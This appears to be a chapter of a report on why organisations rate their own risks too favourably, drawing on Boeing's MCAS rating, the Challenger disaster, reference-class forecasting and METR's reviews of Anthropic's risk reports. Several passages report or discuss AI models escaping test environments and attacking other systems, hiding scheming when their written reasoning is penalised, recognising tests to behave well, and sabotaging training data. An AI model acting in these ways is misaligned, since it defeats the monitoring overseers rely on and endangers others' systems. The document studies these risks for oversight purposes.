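A well-documented case of a self-rating that proved too favourable comes from aviation. The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights shortly after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

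Boeing used a scale of minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic to rate the hazard of its MCAS software activating when it shouldn't. It chose "major" for normal flight, which meant that the failure might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload, and that it had to be rare. When Boeing extended the software to low speeds in 2016, its pilots tried the new version in a simulator and the company left the rating unchanged.

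The rating assumed that the pilots would act as a safeguard. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, Boeing expected a crew to:

- notice the movement from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier controls;
- counter it at once with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength;
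- recognise continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser and carry out the memorised procedure, which includes switching off the electric trim.

Boeing's pilots tested this in a simulator, but they moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating the faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the bad sensor reading also made one pilot's control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews faced several problems at once rather than the single one tested.

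The NTSB compared the responses Boeing had assumed with flight recordings from the two flights that crashed and the Lion Air flight just before the first crash. None of the three crews responded as assumed. On the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain switched off the electric trim only after several nose-down movements, then switched it back on before turning it off again. That aircraft landed safely. On the next flight, the software moved the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until the last few. So the assumed response was possible, but a rating of "major" depended on crews making it promptly and reliably.

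The rating also determined how much analysis Boeing had to do. According to Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, a "major" rating did not require the two more rigorous analyses that apply to hazardous and catastrophic failures. One works out what happens if each part fails, and the other works back from a disaster to its possible causes. Either could have drawn attention to the fact that a single sensor could activate MCAS. Because the rating was favourable, Boeing did not have to do the work most likely to show that it was wrong. AI companies face the same danger if they skip expert examination of a model because it did poorly on quick automated tests, since experts might find abilities that the tests missed.

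Official investigators agreed that the assumptions were wrong but differed in how much they blamed Boeing. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots. It also noted that the assumptions followed Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance and that Boeing used them for all its models. According to the NTSB's summary of its recommendations, manufacturers could make such assumptions under that guidance without clear direction on multiple alerts. The Indonesian investigators also called the assumptions incorrect but consistent with industry practice.

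The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* is harsher. It describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and found the result "catastrophic". Official guidance was based on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result. The session suggests that Boeing already had a reason to question its rating, so better guidance alone might not have fixed it.

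This rating is well documented because two aircraft crashed. Boeing rated many other hazards on the same assumptions, and investigators had no reason to examine most of them. The case shows in detail how a rating can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Why self-ratings come out too high

An overly favourable rating can have several causes, and whether the rater believes the rating depends on the cause. The best-known cause is the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. People tend to predict that a task will go better than similar tasks have gone, because they imagine the steps of their own plan and overlook how often plans go wrong.

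In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students finishing a psychology thesis to predict when they would hand it in.

| Estimate or result | Average number of days |
|---|---|
| If everything went as well as it possibly could | 27.4 |
| Best guess | 33.9 |
| If everything went as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

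Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted, and the average thesis took a week longer than the average worst-case estimate. In another experiment, people who predicted how long someone else would take tended to overestimate. The students had no customer to please and nothing to gain from a wrong date, so this optimistic bias can arise without any incentive.

Asking people to think about what might go wrong does little by itself to make their predictions less optimistic. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), participants described a pessimistic course of events before predicting when they would finish. They could imagine the setbacks but largely ignored them in their predictions. Predicting from the record of similar projects, known as reference-class forecasting, may work better.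 However, all these experiments measured time, and an error about a deadline is only loosely related to an error about safety. The experiments are most relevant to maturity ratings, such as a team's belief that it needs one more month to reach level 8.

A separate problem is that people may read evidence in favour of the answer they want. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people the same papers from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person in each pair played the injured rider and the other played the driver. Both guessed what the judge had awarded and earned a bonus if they were close. The riders' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the drivers' when people learned their role before reading the papers, but only about $6,900 higher when they learned it afterwards. Knowing which answer they wanted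 seems to have changed how people read the evidence, even though they had a reason to be accurate.

A team might do something similar with its test results. Suppose the invented security agent damages a server in 20% of test runs. The team reruns each failed test once, suspecting a faulty set-up, and keeps the second result. It will report a failure rate of about 4% (20% of 20%). Each rerun could be defensible, but the reported rate is biased because the team reruns only the failures.

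A commercial incentive can bias how people read the evidence, but it can also lead them to give a rating they don't believe. The House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to move to the MAX. It also found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring more certification work and training. These findings are good evidence of a motive for playing down the software, but they don't prove that the engineers who chose "major" were thinking of Southwest. The difference between bias and dishonesty matters because the threat of a penalty can deter a false statement but has less effect on someone who has sincerely misread the evidence.

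An honest rating can also be changed or withheld before it reaches decision-makers, because people hold back bad news from their superiors. This tendency, which psychologists call the mum effect, was part of the reason NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a freezing morning in January 1986. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that engineers at the booster rockets' manufacturer had first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C). The engineers' managers had reversed that advice the night before the launch. The officials could have judged every report they received fairly and still made the same mistake.

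The choice of tests can mislead even an honest and well-informed rater. Boeing's test pilots could report accurately on what they saw in the simulator, but the tests chosen for them left out the faulty sensor. When a team rates its own system, the people who choose the tests usually know where the system is weak. They may avoid those weaknesses on purpose, or may test only the uses they designed the system for.

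### Engineers and managers on the space shuttle

People who are close to the work do not always rate it too favourably. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, wrote in his appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000 NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

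The later record supports the engineers' estimate. NASA flew 110 more missions after Challenger and lost one more shuttle, Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing any shuttle in those 110 flights would have been about 1 in 900. At 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been about two in three. The comparison is imperfect because NASA improved the design after the accident, and Feynman spoke to the engineers when everyone already knew that a shuttle could explode. Even so, hindsight can't reasonably explain a thousandfold difference between the estimates.

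So the people who knew the shuttle in the most detail were far less optimistic than those above them. Closeness to the work can't cause the bias by itself, and it can protect against it. But Feynman's figures for failure of the shuttle's main engines fit this pattern less neatly.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
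| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Rocketdyne's engineers probably knew the engines best, but they worked for the company that sold them, and their estimate was more than 30 times as favourable as that of NASA's own engineers. The most pessimistic estimate came from an outsider. One set of four estimates isn't enough to separate the effect of knowing the engines from the effect of working for the seller, but it fits the idea that engineers see more of the problems and that the seller's employees see fewer, or mention fewer.

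Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' figure but did not claim to know which was right. The managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, which is the public-sector equivalent of a commercial incentive. Or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they and their engineers communicated so badly that bad news did not reach them.

Feynman also found a clear case of motivated reading. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints in the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion had gone a third of the way through, and NASA took this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. NASA's staff had read a warning as reassurance because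 the earlier flights had come home safely. The company behind the security agent would make the same mistake if a person stopped the agent just before it wiped a customer's database and the team recorded this as a successful test of human approval.

### What is known about AI companies

Nobody has published a study like the check on the 16 defence contractors that compares a group of AI companies' own ratings with an independent rating of the same systems. The catastrophes that the top tiers describe are also too rare to test the ratings against. The available evidence is a handful of individual cases and some research on related judgements.

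One of the clearest cases is Anthropic's February 2026 rating for known types of biological and chemical weapon. The company judged the rating one band too favourable after discovering the gap in its filters. The mistake resembles Boeing's, because both ratings depended on a safeguard that the raters trusted but had not checked under the conditions where it had to work. But Anthropic's is a single case, and the raters may have been misinformed rather than biased. METR found that another of Anthropic's ratings lacked adequate support, which does not mean the rating was wrong.

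There is better evidence that AI companies choose favourable tests when they measure performance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found that Meta had tried out 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. A company that can test many versions and publish only the best score will tend to get a flattering result, partly through luck. Chatbot Arena is a contest for publicity, so the finding doesn't show that Meta would treat a safety test the same way. But a safety team that tried many sets of safeguards against the same test and reported only the best result would face the same statistical problem.

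People can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but the tools, which dated from early 2025, had made them 19% slower. Current tools are far more capable, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help. Staff who overestimate how much AI speeds up their research would report that a model is closer to automating that research, which would raise its risk rating, whereas optimism about the model's safety could lower it.

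AI companies have strong reasons to prefer a low risk rating, because a higher one can delay a release, require costly safeguards and worry customers. Yet they have sometimes given their own models a higher risk rating, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did in its August report. These cases show that the two companies do not always choose the most convenient rating.

These cases are weaker evidence against bias than they seem. OpenAI's tier measures dangerous capability, and a finding that a model can break into hardened systems also shows that it is very good at computer security, which some customers will pay for. Release depended instead on how OpenAI judged the safeguards, and it judged them favourably. Ratings of safeguards and residual risk are therefore a better place to look for the effect of commercial incentive than ratings of capability.

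Anthropic's higher ratings are stronger evidence on this point because they measure residual risk, and reporting that a product has become riskier does not help to market it. The timing weakens this evidence, though, because the misalignment rating rose after well-publicised security incidents, when keeping the old rating would have been embarrassing. A rating that rises only after an incident may honestly reflect new evidence, but it does not help anyone who relied on the old rating before the incident.

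There may also be pressure in the other direction. A safety team will be blamed for missing a danger but may only annoy its colleagues by raising a false alarm, so its members could lean towards caution even if the executives above them lean towards release. The bias would then depend on who gives the final rating, much as it did at NASA. In the case of the security agent, an executive could look for this bias by asking the engineers who ran the tests for their own rating and comparing it with the one in the summary.

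## What can an organisation do to correct its own ratings?

Asking the engineers for their own rating takes little effort, but it only reveals information that someone has held back. It doesn't help when the whole team sincerely believes a rating that is too favourable. In that case, the organisation needs people with no stake in the project, or evidence from other projects.

### Assessors from outside the project

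GAO's guide to readiness assessment gives detailed instructions for using such people. It has five steps:

1. The project manager drafts a plan with the purpose, the definitions of the levels and a procedure for dissent. The assessment team then checks and revises it.
2. The team lists the critical technologies, meaning those that are new, or used in a new way, and that the system needs in order to meet its requirements.
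3. The team agrees with the manager on what evidence would be enough, verifies the test results, and gives each technology a level.
4. The team writes a report. Managers check its facts and add a written response.
5. Decision-makers receive the report before they have to decide, and choose what to do about any immature technology.

For a major decision, GAO recommends three to five experts from outside the project, such as academics, staff of independent laboratories or retired employees. They sign statements of independence, and the plan records their credentials. Project staff can observe, because much of the value comes from the discussion. If a field has too few independent experts, a separate review board checks the team's methods and conclusions.

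GAO considers optimism "pervasive" in the programmes it audits. Managers assume that lessons from earlier programmes will help them, so they look less closely at a technology's maturity. They may also accept an immature technology because its promised performance attracts funding. Contractors tend to be most optimistic just before the government awards a contract. In its 2016 draft of the guide, GAO added that organisations cut assessments short when they have urgent needs, such as a gap in battlefield equipment.

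A biased team can leave a weak part off the list in step 2 instead of inflating its level. In 2002 GAO found that the US Army had not identified all the critical technologies in Crusader, an artillery system, partly because it had worked with some of them for so long. The Navy's 2015 assessment of its $126 billion Columbia submarine programme also omitted several technologies and so understated the risk. The minimum rule can't correct for these omissions, because it takes the lowest rating among the parts that were rated. The maker of the invented security agent could make the same mistake by rating the language model and forgetting the software that controls which servers the agent may access.

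GAO's team is also not fully independent, because the project manager drafts the plan, often recruits the team, and supplies most of the documents. At an AI company, an engineer from another department may not care when the security agent launches, but may own shares that would gain value from the launch.

More than 180 experts advised GAO on the guide, but nobody has tested its steps in a controlled trial. In one of the guide's examples, an independent Navy team checked two contractors' self-ratings for a radar jammer in 2019 and confirmed that the technology was available. This example doesn't show how often such teams catch an inflated rating.

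### Reference-class forecasting

A team can also keep making its own estimates but correct them with reference-class forecasting. It finds similar finished projects, records how far each one overran, and adjusts its estimate to match. This counters the planning fallacy because the adjustment is based on what happened to other projects rather than on the team's view of its own plan.

The UK Treasury has published standard adjustments for public projects since 2003, based on a review of 50 large projects by the consultants Mott MacDonald. They include these ranges:

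| Type of project | Add to the schedule | Add to the capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2–39% | 4–51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1–20% | 3–44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 6–66% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 10–54% | 10–200% |

A team starts at the top of the range and moves down only as it deals with the known causes of overruns, such as a poor business case. Suppose a team expects a new computer system to cost £10 million. The full adjustment of 200% raises the estimate to £30 million. If the team has dealt with the causes of 40% of the expected overrun, the adjustment falls to 120% and the estimate to £22 million.

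Optimism can return at that last step, because the team has every reason to believe it has dealt with the causes. The Treasury therefore wants tangible, independently verified evidence before anyone reduces the adjustment. A team can also lower the adjustment by putting its project in the wrong class. Calling an unusual building "standard" cuts the maximum cost adjustment from 51% to 24%.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who helped develop the method, described an early use of it in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% to reach about £320 million. In 2004 consultants compared the line with earlier rail projects, a fifth of which had overrun by more than 57%. Adding 57% to the base cost gave £400 million. The line cost £776 million, even though the city built only part of it. The £400 million estimate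 was closer than the promoters' figure, but it was still only about half the final cost.

One case can't settle whether the method works, because a fifth of projects should exceed such a forecast even if it does. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with the usual ones on a set of real projects and found that it forecast both cost and time most accurately. All this evidence, like the research on the planning fallacy, is about money and deadlines, not safety.

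It is hard to say which past projects are similar enough to a new AI model to help predict its safety. The developer's earlier models are the obvious choice, but there are few of them and most were less capable. Suppose a company has released ten models without a serious incident. If the true chance of an incident were 26% per release, ten releases without one would still happen about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). The record therefore can't rule out a risk of one in four, even if the eleventh model is just like the others. Adding competitors' models would provide more cases, but would count only the incidents that competitors disclose.

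A company may do better to look for a class of similar claims, such as claims that a test environment is sealed. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic, like OpenAI, have disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems. Nobody has published a count of the environments that held, so the failure rate can't be calculated from these cases. But a team that is nearly certain its own environment is sealed should know that four leading developers have been wrong about theirs.

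### Reviewers who may only lower a rating

If most errors make a system look too ready, an organisation can let reviewers lower readiness ratings but not raise them. On a scale where higher means more dangerous, reviewers may only raise ratings. A senior manager with a deadline then can't change a readiness rating from 6 to 8, though the manager can still press the original raters to give the higher rating. RAIL's panel of language models had a similar rule, but its last reviewer never used it.

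The rule causes needless delay, which grows with the number of reviewers. Suppose a company considers 100 releases, 20 of which have inflated ratings. Each reviewer, working independently, catches an inflated rating 60% of the time and wrongly lowers a correct one 10% of the time.

| Reviewers | Inflated ratings caught, of 20 | Sound releases delayed, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 15.2 |
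| 3 | 18.7 | 21.7 |

The third reviewer catches about two more bad releases and delays six or seven more good ones. The delays are worth accepting if a bad release could wipe a hospital's records, but not if it would only send some reports late. Delay can also do harm, because every week without the security agent leaves vulnerabilities in customers' servers for attackers to find.

Raters may also learn to start one band higher because they expect a reviewer to take a band off, which would cancel the correction. The one-way rule also leaves overly cautious ratings in place, and the project managers in Snow and colleagues' survey biased about a fifth of their reports downward. A company could limit this problem by letting the team submit a new rating when it has new evidence. No study seems to have measured whether one-way rules make ratings more accurate overall.

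### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team looks for flaws in the company's own safety arguments. Two of its members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the pilot report in which Bowman and colleagues rated the sabotage risk from the models of summer 2025. Anthropic published their review with the report.

The public version of Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) omits some passages for security or commercial reasons. The Stress-Testing team could read those passages, and Anthropic asked it whether the omissions were appropriate. This review is useful because a company could otherwise use redactions to hide the weakest part of its argument. For its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again shared the redacted text with the team.

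The reviewers agreed with the rating of "very low" but questioned some of the reasoning and evidence. Anthropic says the reviews helped it substantially revise its threat models and change how it trains models so that their written reasoning is easier to monitor. The reviewers may have agreed with the rating because it was right, or because they were colleagues who shared the raters' assumptions and errors.

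### A Claude model as reviewer

For its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic also had its own model Claude Mythos 5 review the misalignment section before publication. The French technology site Clubic reports that the model could search much of the company's internal Slack messages, confidential documents and source code. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it opened with an acknowledgement of the model's conflict of interest.

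The review judged the section honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed internally, and contained three criticisms:

- One passage was more reassuring than the facts supported. It relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but did not discuss that this mechanism had repeatedly failed for a collection of alignment research.
- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative of the period, when it could have published a summary without the sensitive details.
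- The rise in the risk rating owed more to other developers' systems than to Anthropic's models.

Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and added qualifications to the section. It thought the third criticism went a little too far, because some of its uncertainty came from incidents with its own systems.

The model had much better access than the outside reviewers. Reviewers from the evaluator METR had only the internal version of the report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They could not search the company's messages for failures that the report left out. A model also has no salary or shares to lose, and a company can use it on every draft.

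But Anthropic trained the model, chose what it could see and wrote its instructions. A company that disliked a review could change the instructions and run the review again. If employees used Claude to help write the report, the reviewer may also share the authors' blind spots. And the section is mainly about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Model 2, so the reviewer was helping to judge whether it was itself dangerous.

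The reviewer concluded that "low" was defensible and that the arguments might even support a lower rating. Both an honest model and a misaligned model trying to avoid suspicion could reach that conclusion, so it is weak evidence about which kind of model wrote it. The third criticism has a similar problem because it moves the blame away from Claude. The data failure is different because an employee can check whether it happened, whatever the model's motives. A company's own model can therefore help find facts that people can check, but its opinion of the final rating should count for little.

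### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But a safety case, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term, has to justify deploying a system.

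Several of OpenAI's guidelines could reduce the bias in a team's judgement of its own run. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a run, though none could approve it alone. The leaders responsible for the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically, so no one under pressure would have to decide to stop it. The Indian Express adds that developers should store records of what the models did in a form that nobody can alter.

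Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold them all. He notes that the guidelines call for written dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has already failed and write down why. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) found that this lowered students' confidence in a plan for a flu epidemic more than criticising the plan did. They measured confidence but not accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether the students judged the plan any better.

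Safety cases have a weakness, because someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod aircraft when one of the planes caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that they had treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger.

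Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects something similar in AI. He thinks that because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, reviewers will have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under strong pressure to continue. Companies will then continue dangerously, with formal approval. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases, which suggests they were more than a formality. But it wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions at each stage, so that review is apparently optional.

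### Can internal critics change a decision?

An internal reviewer's objection can only correct a rating if someone acts on it. Frenkel and colleagues report that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face break-in, worried that the company wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. The reporters saw the messages, but the account of what followed comes from employees who spoke anonymously.

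In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports their warning that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risk. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who can't see the evidence may become more cautious about disagreeing.

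Who safety staff report to also matters. AI Datum Point's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report* describes a reorganisation before August in which OpenAI put safety and research under one vice president, who reports to the chief research officer. This may help safety staff learn about problems early, but it also makes the same person responsible for safety, the research schedule and settling disputes between them.

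Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, but Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture.

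On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times report, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

Both sides agree that the responsibilities are divided by subject, so they disagree mostly about whether the result is still a team. The division may be older than the dispute, since Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson already described preparedness work as spread across several teams. Anyone relying on OpenAI's ratings needs to know whether somebody still compares the risks across subjects and can object to a release. Jain and the Safety Advisory Group could both do this. After the reported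 change, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so the new arrangement did not prevent unfavourable judgements.

### Scoring past ratings

An organisation can find out whether any of these measures helps by comparing its old ratings with what happened. If the ratings were probabilities, the usual way to score them is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better.

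Suppose the security agent's maker gave each of 20 releases a 10% chance of damaging a customer's data, and five of them did. The maker's score is (5 × 0.9² + 15 × 0.1²) / 20 = 0.21. If it had said 25% each time, its score would have improved to 0.19. With worded ratings, the company can count incidents in each band. If "low" releases cause as much damage as "medium" ones, the executive can't use those two ratings to tell which releases are riskier.

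Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, and meteorological services routinely score their forecasts. Intelligence agencies can score theirs too. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 numerical forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them accurate and, if anything, not confident enough, so experts who rate their own subject are not always overconfident.

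No leading AI developer appears to publish regular scores for its past risk ratings. The closest example is from August, when Anthropic decided to revise its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons after finding that its filters had been off for some contractors. The company had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search the unfiltered exchanges. According to Clubic, the search flagged 1,197 of them. Anthropic's own staff had produced 757, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. People read those 62 and found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

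Anthropic was right to revise the rating even though it found no clear harm, because the safeguard was missing and a lucky outcome doesn't make the original judgement sound. Catastrophes are too rare for a company to score its ratings against them, so it would learn more by scoring the claims that support each rating. In February, Anthropic's raters could have written down how likely it was that the filters covered all the traffic they were meant to cover, and an employee could have checked that within weeks.

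## Does rating by outsiders solve the problem?

A company that scores its own past claims still chooses which claims to score. External review gives outsiders part of that choice. The government assessors who rescored 16 defence contractors could compare their own scores with the companies'. Reviewers of AI companies have mostly only read a risk report, asked questions about it and published an opinion.

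METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has done this for Anthropic at least five times since October 2025. "Sabotage" in the table means harmful action by a misaligned model.

| Review | What Anthropic had concluded | What METR had to go on | METR's view of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible | Unredacted drafts, an internal review, sample test data, written answers, calls with staff | Agreed |
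| March 2026 | The same for Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Agreed |
| May 2026 | The risk of Opus 4.6 automating research was very low | The report and some non-public material | Agreed, but not on the report's evidence |
| October 2026 | Misalignment risk was low | The internal version of the August Risk Report, nothing else | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research was low | Extensive internal data, supplied over about 11 weeks, and staff interviews | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

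### What METR's reviews found

The first review is the clearest example of what an outsider can do. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team its draft on 20 August, with the planned redactions marked. METR sent back a checklist of assumptions its judgement would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model in training for writing down thoughts about deception. A model penalised for this might keep scheming but stop writing about it, so anyone monitoring its written reasoning would see nothing wrong.

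Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been sincere, but Anthropic corrected it only because an outsider followed up.

Other answers were harder to check. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but by publication METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR also relied on Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and it could not verify them.

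METR counted three significant weaknesses in the final report, down from six in an earlier draft of its review:

- Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that concealing a bad motive might not be complex, and that training could make it a habit which needs no written reasoning at all.
- The model might recognise tests and behave well in them. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out.
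- Anthropic rated how complicated each kind of sabotage would be without explaining how it decided. Poisoning a future model's training data might be quite easy if the company took no precautions.

METR used worded bands inconsistently too. It agrees in its summary that the risk is "low", but in its conclusion some pages later it agrees that the risk is "very low".

The problem of models recognising tests came up again in March, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. The main disagreement was over how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were. METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more. By August, Anthropic's Risk Report listed among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believed, though Anthropic may have reached that view without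 METR's help.

The May review was the harshest. To estimate how close Opus 4.6 was to automating research, Anthropic had surveyed staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. It added that its own earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research dangerously before it replaced the researchers.

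Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. The company redacted nothing, but the reviewers changed some wording and clarified a few points after it commented. According to Mowshowitz, they questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. "Low" was also easier to accept than the "very low" of earlier reports, because it allows for more risk.

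METR had far more information in November. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

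Both halves of that verdict can be true, because a threshold measures capability and the rating measures residual risk. But a warning threshold is meant to give a company time to prepare before the risk rises, and a company that misses the crossing loses that time even if its current rating is right.

### Accepting the rating while doubting the argument

METR agreed five times, but its agreement often rested on something other than Anthropic's argument. In March METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In May METR said it would probably have rejected the rating if it had relied only on the report. It accepted "very low" because its own tests, and the absence of any public account of the model automating a key field, supported that rating.

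A reviewer can reasonably accept a correct rating even if the report is sloppy, because rejecting it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how dangerous the model was.

But most of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6, so it can't show that the company had good grounds for its rating. It also doesn't help rate the next model, which starts without a record. METR's criticisms therefore matter more than its agreement to an organisation that wants to reuse Anthropic's methods.

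A clean pilot is also a poor guide to what will happen at full scale. Suppose the invented security agent runs for eight weeks on the servers of 200 pilot customers, and each week it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of damaging a given customer's data. The chance that nothing goes wrong in the pilot is about 85%. At the same rate, an agent deployed to 10,000 customers would damage the data of about 52 of them a year. If the model hid its sabotage, the pilot would be even less likely to reveal the problem.

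METR's way of grading arguments makes the gap harder to see. Its first review used the grades "sufficient", "non-critical" and "critical", and reserved "critical" for flaws severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the key conclusion. A seriously flawed argument therefore gets "non-critical" if the reviewer believes the conclusion for other reasons. Anthropic's main claim got "non-critical" for both its reasoning and its evidence. It would be more useful to grade the argument as if the reviewer knew nothing else, then give a separate opinion on the rating. METR came close to that in May, when it stated what it would have concluded from the report alone.

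METR also publishes its assessment of the report as it first received it. For both 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6, it wrote a second version covering Anthropic's planned corrections, but recommended that people read the first. The first version records the errors the company made before it had outside help, which the corrected report would not show.

### AI Assurance Levels

Five reviews by one organisation are hard to compare because each had different access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify.

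| Level | What the auditors do |
|---|---|
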